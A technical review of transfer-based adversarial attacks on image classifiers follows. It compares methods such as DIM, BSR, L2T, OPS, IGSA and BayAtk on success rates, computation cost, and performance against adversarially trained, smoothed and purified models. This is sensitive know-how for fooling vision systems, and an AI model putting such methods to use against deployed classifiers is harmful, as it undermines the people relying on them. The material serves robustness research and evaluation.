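| Standard surrogate | 31.2 | 45.3 | 48.2 | 49.2 |
| Adversarially trained, 2/255 | 77.8 | 74.0 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| Adversarially trained, 4/255 | 70.5 | 65.9 | 61.9 | 58.2 |

As $p$ increases, the standard surrogate improves and the other two get worse. The effect gets its name from the graph, where the changes in success separate like opening scissors.

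Counting all images, constant resizing raised the standard surrogate's average from 44.0% to 58.6% but lowered the 4/255 surrogate's from 76.0% to 65.7%. The 4/255 surrogate did worse on every victim, with drops ranging from 5.1 points on Inception-v3 to 16.2 on ConvNeXt, though it still transferred better than the standard one. Leaving resizing on when testing a model's robustness with such a surrogate will therefore weaken the attack and make the model look more robust than it is.

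The effect is weaker on small images. On CIFAR-10, constant resizing lowered transfer from two adversarially trained surrogates by 7.1 and 8.4 points. Transfer from a standard ResNet-18 rose by 3.9 points at $p=0.4$ but only 0.5 at $p=1$. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the effect almost disappeared, ranging from −0.1 to +1.5 points across seven surrogates.

The victim's training may be part of the reason, since all the CIFAR-100 victims were adversarially trained. With one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 surrogate, resizing at $p=0.8$ lowered transfer by 6.8 points against a standard VGG-16 but made no real difference (+0.1) against an adversarially trained victim.

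Jiang and Chen also added resizing to ten attacks, including variance tuning, Admix, SIA, PGN and BSR, with Swin as the victim. Resizing lowered success for all ten on the adversarially trained surrogate and raised it for nine on the standard one. Because the attacks share images and models, the researchers estimate that these results amount to only four or five independent tests. The average effects were small, at −3.9 points on the adversarially trained surrogate and +0.8 points on the standard one.

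### How much adversarial training does it take?

Jiang and Chen used six ResNet-50s as surrogates and Swin as the victim to find where resizing stops helping. The ResNet-50s differed only in the budget of their adversarial training.

| Training budget | Success without resizing, % | Success with resizing, % | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 41.2 | 54.2 | +13.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4 | 82.9 | −5.5 |
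| 1/255 | 86.0 | 79.1 | −6.9 |
| 2/255 | 78.4 | 65.9 | −12.5 |
| 4/255 | 62.2 | 51.3 | −10.9 |
| 8/255 | 44.4 | 37.8 | −6.6 |

Even the weakest adversarial training reversed the effect. The reversal is less clear with ViT as the victim, because the changes at 0.5/255 and 1/255 are within sampling error and only the larger budgets definitely hurt transfer.

Without resizing, slight adversarial training of the surrogate more than doubled the success rate, from 41.2% to 88.4%. Resizing added far less to the standard surrogate, so here too a better surrogate helped more than a better distribution.

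### Resizing and shifting

DIM resizes the image, and its padding also shifts it. Jiang and Chen tested each change alone and both together, on six surrogates and three victims. On adversarially trained surrogates, resizing reduced transfer by 9.7 points on average and shifting reduced it by 2.3. On standard surrogates, shifting improved transfer by 8.5 points and resizing improved it by 4.4. An attacker who doesn't know how the surrogate was trained would therefore do better to shift the image than to resize it.

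TIM's blur reduced transfer from adversarially trained surrogates by 18.4 points, far more than real shifts did. This is further evidence that the blur is a poor substitute for real shifts.

### Does gradient noise explain the effect?

Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing averages out noise in the gradient but also turns the gradient away from its original direction. A standard network's gradient is noisy, so the averaging helps more than the change in direction hurts. An adversarially trained network's gradient is already steady, so resizing does little except turn it.

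Their simplified model treats the gradient as a useful signal plus random noise. Let $\rho$ be the squared length of the signal divided by that of the noise, $c$ the cosine between the signal before and after resizing, and $k$ the factor by which resizing and averaging reduce the noise relative to the signal. The attacker's aim, with 1 for perfect, is then

$$A_{\text{plain}} = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{resized}} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+k/\rho}}$$

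When $c = 0.9$ and $k = 0.1$, resizing improves the aim of a noisy gradient ($\rho = 1$) from 0.71 to 0.86 but worsens that of a steady gradient ($\rho = 40$) from 0.99 to 0.90.

Measurements on 15 ImageNet surrogates partly support this account. Jiang and Chen averaged the gradients from 20 resized copies of an input and compared the variance of that average with the noise in one ordinary gradient. The ratio was between 0.04 and 0.52 for the six standard networks, and between 1.4 and 135 for eight of the nine adversarially trained ones. Resizing changed the gradient's direction by similar amounts in both groups.

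However, the attack uses only one resized copy per step. If the copies are independent, a single copy has 20 times the variance of an average of 20, which puts five of the six standard networks above 1 as well. Yet resizing still helps all of them. Momentum averages over steps, but it also averages out fluctuations in ordinary gradients, so it doesn't obviously explain this result.

Other results also fit the account badly:

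- The network trained with a budget of 8/255 has a noisy gradient, with $\rho = 0.4$ and a variance ratio of 0.03. Resizing should help it but costs 6.6 points.
- Variance tuning already averages over nearby points, so it should have little noise left to remove. On the standard surrogate it gained 1.9 points from resizing, the most of the ten attacks, while MI-FGSM gained 0.2. These differences are small, so this is only weak evidence.
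- Resizing did the most damage to SSM on the adversarially trained surrogate, at 15.6 points. Jiang and Chen predicted in advance that SSM would make the gradient steadier, which could have explained the damage. It made the gradient much less steady.

They also used the measured constants to predict the effect of resizing for seven surrogates they had not attacked from before. They predicted that it would hurt all seven, but it hurt only two. This failure means that nobody can yet use the model to choose a distribution. It does not refute the model itself, because the constants came from averages of 20 copies and the attack did not use such averages.

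### Does the gradient probe predict or only correlate?

Jiang and Chen also propose a simpler test, local gradient consistency (LGC). The attacker adds five small noise images $e_k$, with values up to 1/255, and measures how much the gradient turns:

$$\mathrm{LGC}(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\cos\big(\nabla L(x),\, \nabla L(x+e_k)\big)$$

The attacker turns resizing off if the average over a batch of images exceeds 0.92, and otherwise resizes with probability 0.8. The researchers chose this rule and recorded its predictions before testing it on the same seven surrogates.

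| Surrogate | Training | LGC | Effect of resizing, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Standard | 0.390 | +23.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | Standard | 0.759 | +14.2 |
| Inception-v3 | Standard | 0.814 | +9.8 |
| ConvNeXt | Standard | 0.875 | +16.2 |
| ViT | Standard | 0.902 | +13.2 |
| ConvNeXt | Adversarial | 0.999 | −2.2 |
| ViT with a convolutional first stage | Adversarial | 1.000 | −0.8 |

The rule predicted the correct sign in all seven cases, although the last effect is within sampling error. The same seven predictions could have been made from how the networks had been trained. Over 27 combinations of surrogate and dataset, predictions from the probe and from the training history were each right 21 times. On CIFAR-100, where there was hardly any effect to predict, the probe was right in three cases out of seven.

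LGC correlates strongly with the effect of resizing, at −0.83 for both the seven ImageNet surrogates and the thirteen CIFAR-10 surrogates, but the correlation mostly reflects the gap between two clusters. Among the nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 surrogates, the loss from resizing ranged from 4.2 to 10.0 points, although LGC was close to its maximum for all of them. Across six training budgets, the correlation was −0.87, but it weakened to −0.33 without the single standard network.

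Applying the rule to each image separately is a more demanding test. If LGC measured the cause, turning off resizing for high-scoring images should do little harm. For the standard ViT, the rule turned it off for 61.7% of images and lost 7.4 points, compared with about 8.2 if the same share were chosen at random. For ConvNeXt, the loss was 6.4 points, compared with about 6.9 at random. Within a network, the probe is barely better than chance at finding the images that don't benefit from resizing.

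LGC therefore predicts which of two groups a network belongs to, but there is little evidence that it measures what makes resizing help or hurt. It could still be useful for a downloaded network with an unknown training history, a case that Jiang and Chen did not test.

### When the image changes after the attack

A distribution that suits the surrogate can still omit changes made to the image before classification, such as compression or rotation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample*, distinguish two problems. Limited sampling coverage means the attacker draws too few samples to include the most damaging changes. Distribution mismatch means the changes the attacker samples differ in kind from those the image undergoes.

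Their tests show how specific the protection can be. The table gives targeted success rates on ResNet-34, which is both the surrogate and the victim, so failures come from the change to the image, not a change of model.

| Success rate after each change, % | Blur | JPEG compression | Rotation by 10° | Perspective change | Resizing, rotation and perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 77.1 | 87.5 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
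| TIM | 87.5 | 93.8 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| BSR | 68.8 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| DIM | 91.7 | 93.8 | 39.6 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| Expectation over Transformation | 91.7 | 100.0 | 40.3 | 33.3 | 22.9 |
| Inverse Gradient Sample-based Attack | 97.2 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 27.8 | 50.8 |

TIM's smooth perturbations survive blur and compression but not rotation. BSR, which samples rotations, does far better than TIM after rotation but worse after blur. Most of these rates are multiples of 1/48, which suggests about 48 images per test, so only the large differences are informative.

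The Inverse Gradient Sample-based Attack (IGSA) searches for changes that weaken the attack instead of listing them. At each step, it draws 20 random noise images, moves each in the direction that weakens the attack most, and adjusts the adversarial image to succeed despite them. MEF similarly moves its neighbours towards lower loss. Although IGSA never samples rotations, it matches BSR after rotation.

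Harmful pixel noise does not always do better than Expectation over Transformation. After a perspective change, Expectation over Transformation led by 33.3% to 27.8% on ResNet-34 and by 43.6% to 21.6% on ViT, so the noise evidently can't replace every geometric change.

The theoretical argument for IGSA is that random samples cover the space of possible changes poorly. Zhang and colleagues show that with $n$ random samples in $m$ dimensions, the distance from the nearest sample to the most damaging change shrinks only as $n^{-1/m}$, so halving it takes $2^m$ times as many samples. For an image with 196,608 values, they estimate that IGSA needs about 350 million times fewer samples than random drawing, assuming each sample moves just 0.01% closer to the most damaging change. This estimate mainly reflects how impractical it is to find one exact pattern at random, which an averaging attack does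 not need to do.

The measured advantage is much smaller. With 20 samples on an adversarially trained ResNet-152, IGSA succeeded on 89.7% of images and Expectation over Transformation succeeded on 34.2%. With 100 samples, the rates were 98.3% and 78.5%. Zhang and colleagues also report that IGSA needs only 15 samples to reach 95%, which is hard to reconcile with the 89.7% rate with 20.

The search for harmful noise may not explain the whole gain either. In a control experiment, the attacker moved the noise with the same kind of gradient step but updated the image in the usual way. This averaged 61.4% across four kinds of change, compared with 71.9% for IGSA.

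Adversarial examples protected against later changes can still transfer between models. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, DIM reached 78.0% on ResNet-34 and 66.4% on ViT, while IGSA reached 83.0% and 79.2%. Combining them gave 91.0% and 89.6%, so sampling harmful noise and sampling sizes seem to help in different ways.

### What can an attacker measure without the victim?

A good distribution has to keep the object recognisable. An attacker can check this using only the surrogate, by measuring its accuracy on transformed copies of clean images. Li and colleagues did the equivalent for sampled weights by measuring the accuracy of the sampled networks.

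The samples should also vary whatever differs between models, so that it cancels in the average. Using the surrogate alone, one can measure how much its gradient varies from sample to sample, but not whether other models lack the part that varies.

Preserving what models share is the hardest requirement to check because, as Fan and colleagues concede, an attacker cannot identify shared features without access to the victim. Even access to the victim's gradients gives limited help. Jiang and Chen measured the cosine similarity between the signs of the surrogate's and victim's gradients. For the standard surrogate, resizing increased this similarity on all three victims, but only by about 0.005. For adversarially trained surrogates, the similarity fell by 0.0004 on average, and only two of nine surrogate-victim pairs showed a change clearly different from zero.

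At the original image, this agreement was unrelated to whether resizing changed the attack's outcome. Tracking the victim's response through all ten steps worked better, but the best measure explained only about 12% of the variation between images.

In practice, an attacker can instead use other public models as stand-ins for the victim, as Cao and colleagues did to tune ViT-EnsembleAttack. How well this works depends on how closely the stand-ins resemble the victim. On CIFAR-10, for example, an attacker who tested resizing against the adversarially trained stand-in would have found it harmless, then lost 6.8 points against the standard VGG-16.

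## What does each extra sample cost?

The cost of attacking one image is the number of steps $T$, times the gradient evaluations per step on each surrogate $N$, times the number of surrogates $M$. Some attacks also have a one-off cost $C$, such as fine-tuning the surrogate or training a generator, which the attacker spreads over all $n$ images:

$$\text{cost per image} = T \times N \times M + \frac{C}{n}$$

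MI-FGSM takes ten steps with one gradient evaluation each, for a total of 10 evaluations. Averaging over 20 copies at each step raises the total to 200, and doing the same on four surrogates raises it to 800. LGV uses a different saved network at each step, so $M$ is still 1.

The table assumes ten steps on one surrogate. Each attack's settings come from its own paper or from the list Zhu and colleagues give for the attacks they compared with L2T.

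| Attack | Gradients averaged at each step | Evaluations per step | Evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | One | 1 | 10 |
| TIM | One, then blurred | 1 | 10 |
| SIM | 5 brightness levels | 5 | 50 |
| DEM | 5 sizes | 5 | 50 |
| L2T | 10 pairs of operations | 10 | 100 |
| Admix | 3 added pictures at 5 brightness levels | 15 | 150 |
| SIA | 20 copies | 20 | 200 |
| BSR | 20 copies | 20 | 200 |
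| BayAtk | 20 masked copies | 20 | 200 |
| Variance tuning | 20 neighbours and the image itself | 21 | 210 |
| OPS, small version | 25 combinations and the image itself | 26 | 260 |
| OPS, large version | 900 combinations and the image itself | 901 | 9,010 |

OPS can require a lot of computation because the number of gradients per step grows with the product of the number of perturbations and the number of operators. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) combines OPS with a different step-size rule, and its pseudocode averages $N_e N_p + 1$ gradients per step for $N_e$ perturbations and $N_p$ operators. Doubling both numbers roughly quadruples the number of gradients.

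The count leaves out some smaller computations, such as transforming the images. L2T's published algorithm also evaluates the loss again after each update to adjust its probabilities, which could add a forward pass per copy.

### Running times

Fan and colleagues timed BayAtk on an Nvidia 4090 graphics card. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and five steps, a batch of 64 images took 4.9 seconds, or about 0.08 seconds per image. The attack fooled Inception-v4 on about 85% of them. With ResNet-152 and ten steps, the attack took 98.8 seconds, and the success rate was about seven percentage points higher.

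The paper does not give the batch size for the slower run, but it was probably also 64. If the 98.8 seconds were for a single image, each gradient evaluation would have taken half a second, which is far too slow for that card. With a batch of 64, each evaluation took 7.7 milliseconds per image on ResNet-152, compared with 0.77 on ResNet-18. This tenfold difference is plausible because ResNet-152 needs about six times as much arithmetic per pass.

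The paper reports that the faster setting cuts the running time to one-fortieth, but 4.9 seconds is about one-twentieth of 98.8. Halving the number of steps makes the attack twice as fast, and the smaller network makes it another ten times faster. Two attacks with the same number of gradient evaluations can therefore differ greatly in running time if they use different surrogates. Mixed precision, which does part of the arithmetic with fewer digits, cut the time further, to 2.5 seconds.

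Extra copies can also add less running time than extra steps, because a graphics card can process many copies of an image at once, while the steps must run one after another. For a single image, 20 copies may take little longer than one. With 64 images and 20 copies of each, the card is probably already at capacity, so more copies take proportionally more time.

### Where more copies stop helping

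Zhu and colleagues ran L2T with 1 to 50 copies per step, using ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The averages below, calculated from their results, are given separately for the two types of victim.

| Copies per step | Evaluations per image | Success on 5 convolutional victims, % | Success on 4 transformers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 89.2 | 52.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 94.1 | 62.7 |
| 5 | 50 | 97.3 | 72.2 |
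| 10 | 100 | 98.5 | 76.9 |
| 20 | 200 | 98.5 | 79.7 |
| 50 | 500 | 99.1 | 82.5 |

The success rate barely changes after ten copies on convolutional victim models, but it is still rising slowly at 50 on transformers. Going from one copy to two adds about ten points on transformers for 10 more evaluations, while going from 20 to 50 adds less than three points for 300 more. Zhu and colleagues suggest using 20 copies because the average over all models levels off there, but that average doesn't show the difference between the two types.

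Wang, Zhang and Zhang tested SIA with 1 to 30 copies and also found no improvement beyond 20. OPS benefits from more than 20 samples, but its gain of almost 18 points when transferring from ResNet-18 to ViT took 35 times the computation.

Extra steps can replace extra copies, since L2T draws new transformations at every step and momentum combines the gradients. With 200 evaluations per image, L2T's attack success rate over ten models, including the surrogate, averaged 91.1% when Zhu and colleagues doubled the copies and 91.4% when they doubled the steps. With 500 evaluations, the same averages were 92.6% with more copies and 92.3% with more steps.

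Applying more operations to each copy can improve transfer without the extra gradient evaluations that more copies require. With ten copies per step, L2T's average on the nine victims rose from 80.7% with one operation per copy to 88.9% with two and 91.2% with five. Using 20 copies with two operations each took twice as many evaluations and reached a slightly lower average of 90.2%.

Results for fewer than ten steps are harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues ran thirteen attacks for up to 100 steps, and most improved steeply until the tenth step and then levelled off. BSR, for example, averaged 59.7% after five steps, 83.9% after ten and 84.1% after 100. They seem to have kept the step size at 1.6/255 for most attacks. If so, five steps can use only half the perturbation budget, and the low early rates reflect smaller perturbations as well as less computation. Fan and colleagues instead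 enlarged the steps so they always added up to 16/255, and BayAtk levelled off at about five steps. Other attacks might also work nearly as well with half the usual number of steps, provided the steps are larger.

### More copies or more surrogates?

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, MI-FGSM needs 10 evaluations per image to attack ResNet-50 alone and 40 to attack four convolutional networks. Using the four networks raises its average success rate on the four transformers from 22.8% to 54.4%. DEM reaches 65.3% on the same transformers with ResNet-50 alone by averaging over five resized copies, which takes 50 evaluations. SIM also needs 50, but its five brightness levels reach only 38.3%. The first few copies can therefore help more than the first few extra surrogates, if the transformation is a good one.

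Extra surrogates help more when an attack already averages over many copies. Wang, Zhang and Zhang ran SIA on an ensemble of at least five convolutional networks and fooled ViT on 94.9% of images and Swin on 99.3%. Zhu and colleagues ran SIA with the same number of copies and steps on four of those networks separately, and fooled ViT on 44% to 50% of images and Swin on 74% to 78%. The ensemble takes at least five times as much computation as one network. Raising the number of copies in L2T from 10 to 50 also multiplies the computation by five, but it raised success on ViT only from 63.7% to 69.7%.

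The gap is large, although the SIA figures come from two papers and so are not a controlled comparison. We would expect such a gap if averaging over copies cannot remove the part of the gradient that is specific to the surrogate. Both comparisons are between one surrogate and four or more, so we can't tell from them where the benefit of adding surrogates levels off.

### Recovering one-off costs

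Training a better surrogate reduces total computation if it saves enough gradient evaluations later. If training takes as much computation as $C$ gradient evaluations and then saves $s$ evaluations per image compared with an equally successful attack, the attacker breaks even after $C/s$ images.

Training on one image takes a forward and a backward pass, which is about as much computation as one gradient evaluation. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so one epoch takes about as much computation as 1.28 million evaluations. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the better surrogate lets the attacker use one copy per step instead of 20, which saves 190 evaluations per image.

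| Method | Training needed | Cost in millions of evaluations | Images needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 5 to 10 extra epochs | 6.4 to 12.8 | 34,000 to 67,000 |
| Bayesian surrogate | Fine-tuning with two gradients per image | 2.6 per epoch | 13,500 per epoch |
| Langevin sampling | Less than half the training of 4 to 6 networks | At most 230 to 350 | At most 1.2 to 1.8 million |

The figures for Langevin sampling assume that training one network from scratch takes 90 epochs, a common length for ResNet-50. LGV and the Bayesian surrogate start from an already trained network, so their figures exclude that earlier training.

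The saving of 190 evaluations is optimistic for the Bayesian attack, which usually averages over several sets of weights at each step. With five sets of weights and five noise images, ten steps take 250 evaluations, more than SIA or BSR. The attack then saves no computation to offset the fine-tuning, so only a higher success rate can justify it.

Most papers test about 1,000 images. With that many, ten epochs of LGV training add 12,800 evaluations per image, more than the large version of OPS uses in total for each image. But an attacker who reuses the surrogate for many more images, or downloads one that is already fine-tuned, needs far fewer evaluations per image.

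Training a generator on ImageNet for one epoch takes at least 1.28 million evaluations of the surrogate, in addition to the generator's own computation. An attack that uses 200 evaluations per image reaches that number after about 6,400 images, so the generator saves surrogate evaluations only if the attacker has more images than that. Each further epoch raises the threshold by about another 6,400 images.

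Some transformation attacks also require training beforehand, though L2T does not. For their comparison, Zhu and colleagues trained a separate ATTA network for each surrogate. They also trained a network on 1,000 extra images for AutoMA, which learns a policy for choosing transformations.

### Comparing attacks at equal computation

A fair comparison gives every attack the same total number of gradient evaluations per image, split between steps and copies in the way that works best for that attack. The step size has to change with the number of steps so that every attack can use the full perturbation budget. Researchers also need to choose these settings without using the victim models, and to report the computation used for any training separately. Since success levels off at different points for different attacks, a curve of success against computation is more informative than a single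 success rate.

The 2026 benchmark does not meet this standard. Wang and colleagues set the number of steps for untargeted attacks at ten but do not fix the number of samples per step, so the same table can include attacks that use 10 evaluations per image and others that use hundreds or thousands. They acknowledge that many recent attacks perform well because they compute more gradients, and recommend that future papers report how much computation their attacks use.

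Attacks that need less computation per step can run more steps, so results from Zhu and colleagues allow a rough comparison at about 200 evaluations per image. The averages again include the surrogate, ResNet-18.

| Attack | Evaluations in ten steps | Success after ten steps, % | Steps for about 200 evaluations | Success with those steps, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM | 50 | 66.1 | 40 | 67.4 |
| Admix | 150 | 71.5 | 13 | About 72 |
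| SSM | 200 | 73.4 | 10 | 73.4 |
| DEM | 50 | 79.0 | 40 | 82.8 |
| SIA | 200 | 82.9 | 10 | 82.9 |
| BSR | 200 | 83.9 | 10 | 83.9 |
| L2T | 100 | 89.4 | 20 | 91.4 |

The Admix figure is interpolated between its results for 10 and 20 steps. With equal computation, DEM catches up with SIA and comes within about a point of BSR, while L2T extends its lead. SIM gains little, perhaps because its brightness levels are fixed, so extra steps add no new transformations.

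In the benchmark, where the surrogate is ResNet-50, DEM is 0.6 points behind SSM and three points behind SIA. If DEM gained as much from extra steps there as it did on ResNet-18, it would overtake both. L2T's lead of 2.4 points over BSR would probably grow, assuming the benchmark used ten copies for L2T and 20 for BSR, as in the table of costs.

Variance tuning would look worse if the benchmark accounted for the number of evaluations. It averages 52.7% with 210 evaluations per image, while DIM averages 49.6% with 10. DEM scores 15 points higher than variance tuning with about a quarter of the evaluations. MEF's seven-point lead over PGN is also more impressive than it appears, because MEF uses 200 evaluations per image and PGN uses 400.

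OPS's lead is the most likely to shrink. Wang and colleagues do not say how many samples they used for it. In Guo and colleagues' tests, OPS beat L2T on ViT by 7 points with 26 evaluations per step and by 25 points with 901. The benchmark's gap on ViT is 27 points, which suggests that it used closer to 901 evaluations, although the surrogates differ. With computation similar to L2T's, OPS might still lead, but probably by much less. It was also behind SIA on Inception-v3 when Liu and colleagues gave both attacks 21 copies.

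For very small samples, DIM and DEM do better than OPS for the same running time. The claim in the OPS paper's abstract that the attack significantly outperforms earlier methods in "both performance and cost" does not hold in that case.

BayAtk is missing from the benchmark, but its timing experiment allows a comparison with L2T across papers. When attacks are transferred from ResNet-18 to Inception-v4, BayAtk reaches about 85% success with 100 evaluations. Zhu and colleagues report 97.4% for L2T with 100 evaluations and 90.4% for DEM with 50. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, BayAtk reaches 97.0% and L2T 94.8%, but BayAtk uses 200 evaluations and L2T uses 100. The two papers' test conditions seem similar, since they report 50.3% and 49.3% for MI-FGSM on this second pair of models. BayAtk's advantage over BSR therefore does not establish that it would beat L2T with equal computation.

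Running simple attacks for longer is unlikely to move them far up the rankings. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of steps from 10 to 100, TIM improved only from 49.3% to 51.8%.

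## Do the gains hold on defended models, chosen labels and multimodal models?

Most of the rankings so far come from ordinary classifiers and from attacks that succeed if the model outputs any wrong label. The 2026 benchmark also includes defended models and targeted attacks, and an attack that does well on one of these tests can do badly on another.

### Three defences

In adversarial training, an inner loop looks for the perturbation that most raises the loss on a training image, and an outer loop changes the weights to lower that loss. Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. This lets the defender prove that small enough perturbations cannot change the result. Diffusion purification adds noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model that is meant to remove both the noise and the perturbation. An ordinary classifier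 then labels the result.

The table shows how well attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues work against each defence. The first column gives the average over the four undefended transformers.

| Success rate, % | Transformers | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 12.3 | 39.7 | 26.2 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 22.8 | 40.6 | 27.4 | 13.3 |
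| TIM | 18.5 | 41.7 | 32.5 | 32.3 |
| PGN | 67.3 | 49.0 | 42.3 | 44.5 |
| Bayesian attack | 71.0 | 48.6 | 36.7 | 24.8 |
| BSR | 77.1 | 44.8 | 33.2 | 32.4 |
| L2T | 79.6 | 48.6 | 39.6 | 42.1 |
| DRA | 82.0 | 70.8 | 85.7 | 75.3 |
| OPS | 94.8 | 60.9 | 69.4 | 88.9 |

### How many of the errors come from the attack?

I-FGSM appears to do far better against adversarial training than against undefended transformers because Wang and colleagues' rates count every misclassified image, including those that the model gets wrong without any attack.

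They do not report the adversarially trained model's error on clean images, but their other results suggest that it is about 38%. The lowest success rate for any untargeted attack on this model is 38.4%. FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM all score between 39% and 41%, although their success rates differ widely on most other models. The simplest explanation is that these attacks have almost no effect on this one.

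Let $r$ be the reported success rate and $c$ the error on clean images. If the attack doesn't accidentally correct any existing errors, the share of correctly classified images that it fools is

$$\frac{r-c}{1-c}$$

With $c$ = 38.4%, that share is about 2% for I-FGSM, 10% for BSR, 37% for OPS and 53% for DRA. If $c$ were 35%, the figures would be 7%, 15%, 40% and 55%. Compared with I-FGSM, BSR causes 51 more errors out of 1,000 images and OPS causes 212 more, whatever the value of $c$.

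The smoothed model probably has the same problem, since I-FGSM's 26.2% is about the lowest success rate of any attack on it. The two models' clean errors together probably add about five percentage points to every attack's average over all 13 models.

### How averaging fares against each defence

Averaging over transformed copies helps least against adversarial training. BSR beats I-FGSM by 65 points on transformers but by only five on the adversarially trained model.

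Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022 with MaskBlock, the first version of BayAtk. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, MaskBlock beat I-FGSM by 17 points on an undefended GoogLeNet. The lead was 11 to 15 points when a defence processed the image first, but only 5 to 6 points on two adversarially trained networks.

A likely reason is that adversarial training removes many of the weaknesses that standard networks share. Every transformed copy goes through the same standard surrogate, so averaging mostly refines a direction that now has little effect on the victim. Changing the surrogate works better. DRA, which fine-tunes its surrogate and does no averaging, beats OPS by 10 points against adversarial training and by 16 against smoothing.

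Attacks that sample noise seem to do better against the two defences that add noise. BSR beats PGN by 10 points on transformers but loses by 9 points against smoothing and by 12 against purification. PGN averages over noisy neighbours up to 3ε away, so its perturbations have to work despite noise somewhat like the defender's. OPS samples noise of the same strength and does best against purification, though it probably also used many more gradient evaluations. The Bayesian attack samples weights but adds no noise to the image, and it reaches only 24.8% against purification.

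These attacks differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. Noise is not the only factor, because TIM's smooth perturbations match BSR's against purification even though TIM samples no noise and uses one-twentieth as many gradients.

The benchmark's other two defences, HGD and NRP, use trained networks to clean the image. They offer little protection against averaging attacks. BSR succeeds on 84.7% of images against HGD and 76.3% against NRP.

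### Why is a chosen label harder?

Let $z_k$ be the victim's score for label $k$, $y$ the true label and $t$ the attacker's chosen label. The conditions for success are

$$\text{untargeted: } z_k > z_y \text{ for some } k \neq y, \qquad \text{targeted: } z_t > z_k \text{ for every } k \neq t$$

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, an untargeted attack succeeds if any of the 999 wrong labels gets a higher probability than the true one, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the chosen label gets a higher probability than all 999 others. Suppose the attacker wants a washer classified as a safe, and the victim model gives the perturbed image probabilities of 0.2 for "washer", 0.3 for "safe" and 0.4 for "stove". This would count as a success for an untargeted attack, but the targeted attack has failed because "safe" is more probable than "washer" but less probable than "stove".

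An untargeted attack can succeed by removing evidence for the true label, and different victim models may then predict different wrong labels. A targeted attack must also add evidence for the chosen label that affects the victim's prediction. For example, if the attacker wants a washer classified as a safe, the surrogate and the victim must use similar features to identify safes as well as washers.

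Targeted attacks run for 300 steps in the benchmark instead of ten, and they still do much worse. The victims in the last two rows are the seven undefended models other than the surrogate.

| Average success, % | BSR | L2T | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, all 13 models | 74.0 | 76.4 | 91.2 |
| Chosen label, all 13 models | 23.6 | 56.6 | 37.7 |
| Chosen label, without the surrogate | 17.2 | 53.0 | 33.8 |
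| Any wrong label, 7 undefended victims | 84.5 | 85.5 | 96.5 |
| Chosen label, 7 undefended victims | 27.0 | 77.6 | 23.7 |

Including the surrogate inflates the targeted averages more than the untargeted ones, because BSR and L2T both reach 100% on the surrogate and much less on the other models. Without the surrogate, BSR's targeted average falls from 23.6% to 17.2%.

BSR and L2T are one point apart on undefended models when any wrong label counts, but 51 points apart when the attack must produce a chosen label, so an untargeted ranking does not reliably predict a targeted one. L2T may benefit from the longer attack, which gives it 30 times as many chances to update its probabilities, but the benchmark does not test this. L2T equals or beats Everywhere Attack, a method designed for targeted attacks, on all 13 models, although Wang and colleagues describe Everywhere Attack as the state of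 the art on nearly all of them.

Targeted success rates drop almost to zero on the three defences in the first table. Excluding OPS, no attack in this comparison exceeds 0.2% against adversarial training, 0.1% against smoothing or 2.9% against purification. Errors on clean inputs hardly affect these figures, since a wrong prediction rarely matches the attacker's label by chance.

The results for OPS look wrong. It reportedly produces the chosen label on 45.2% of images against an adversarially trained model but on only 19.7% against an undefended VGG-16. Wang and colleagues also write that all the attacks have limited effectiveness against defences, which does not fit a rate of 45.2%. Until someone reruns the test, these figures are not good evidence that OPS can force a chosen label on a defended model.

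Averaging over sampled weights also helps when the attack aims for a chosen label. On the four transformers, the average success rate is 0.6% for a plain ensemble of standard networks and 40.7% for the Bayesian attack. Adding a few more surrogates doesn't seem to be enough, at least without also averaging over transformed images.

### Did the benchmark fail to replicate BayAtk?

MaskBlock and BayAtk are quite different attacks, although Wang and colleagues cite the 2025 BayAtk paper as the source of MaskBlock. MaskBlock's 41.8% average in the benchmark is therefore not a failed replication of BayAtk's 94% average over the 20 pairs of surrogate and victim that Fan and colleagues tested.

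| | MaskBlock in the 2022 paper | MaskBlock in the benchmark | BayAtk in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet, Inception, MNASNet | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2, ResNet-152 |
| Mask | One blanked square, 56 pixels wide | Blanked squares along the diagonal | One dimmed square in a 14 by 14 grid |
| Copies per step | Some dozens | One per diagonal square | 20 |
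| Models in the average | 3 convolutional victims per surrogate | 13, including the surrogate, transformers and defences | 5 convolutional victims per surrogate |
| Average success, % | 72.4 | 41.8 | 94.2 |

The diagonal comes from the 2022 paper's formula. The paper's text describes blanking random squares, but the formula uses the same range for rows and columns, so it can reach only the squares from the top left to the bottom right. If the benchmark used squares 56 pixels wide on its 224-pixel images, it only ever masked the same four of the 16 squares, whereas BayAtk can dim any of 196 squares.

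The benchmark result agrees with the 2022 paper, in which MaskBlock beat I-FGSM, but plain MI-FGSM beat MaskBlock on 11 of the 12 pairs of models, with an average of 77.4%. Fan and colleagues did not report MaskBlock combined with momentum alone. When they added it to a strong combination of other attacks, the gain was between 0.3 and 3.6 points, similar to the gain in the benchmark.

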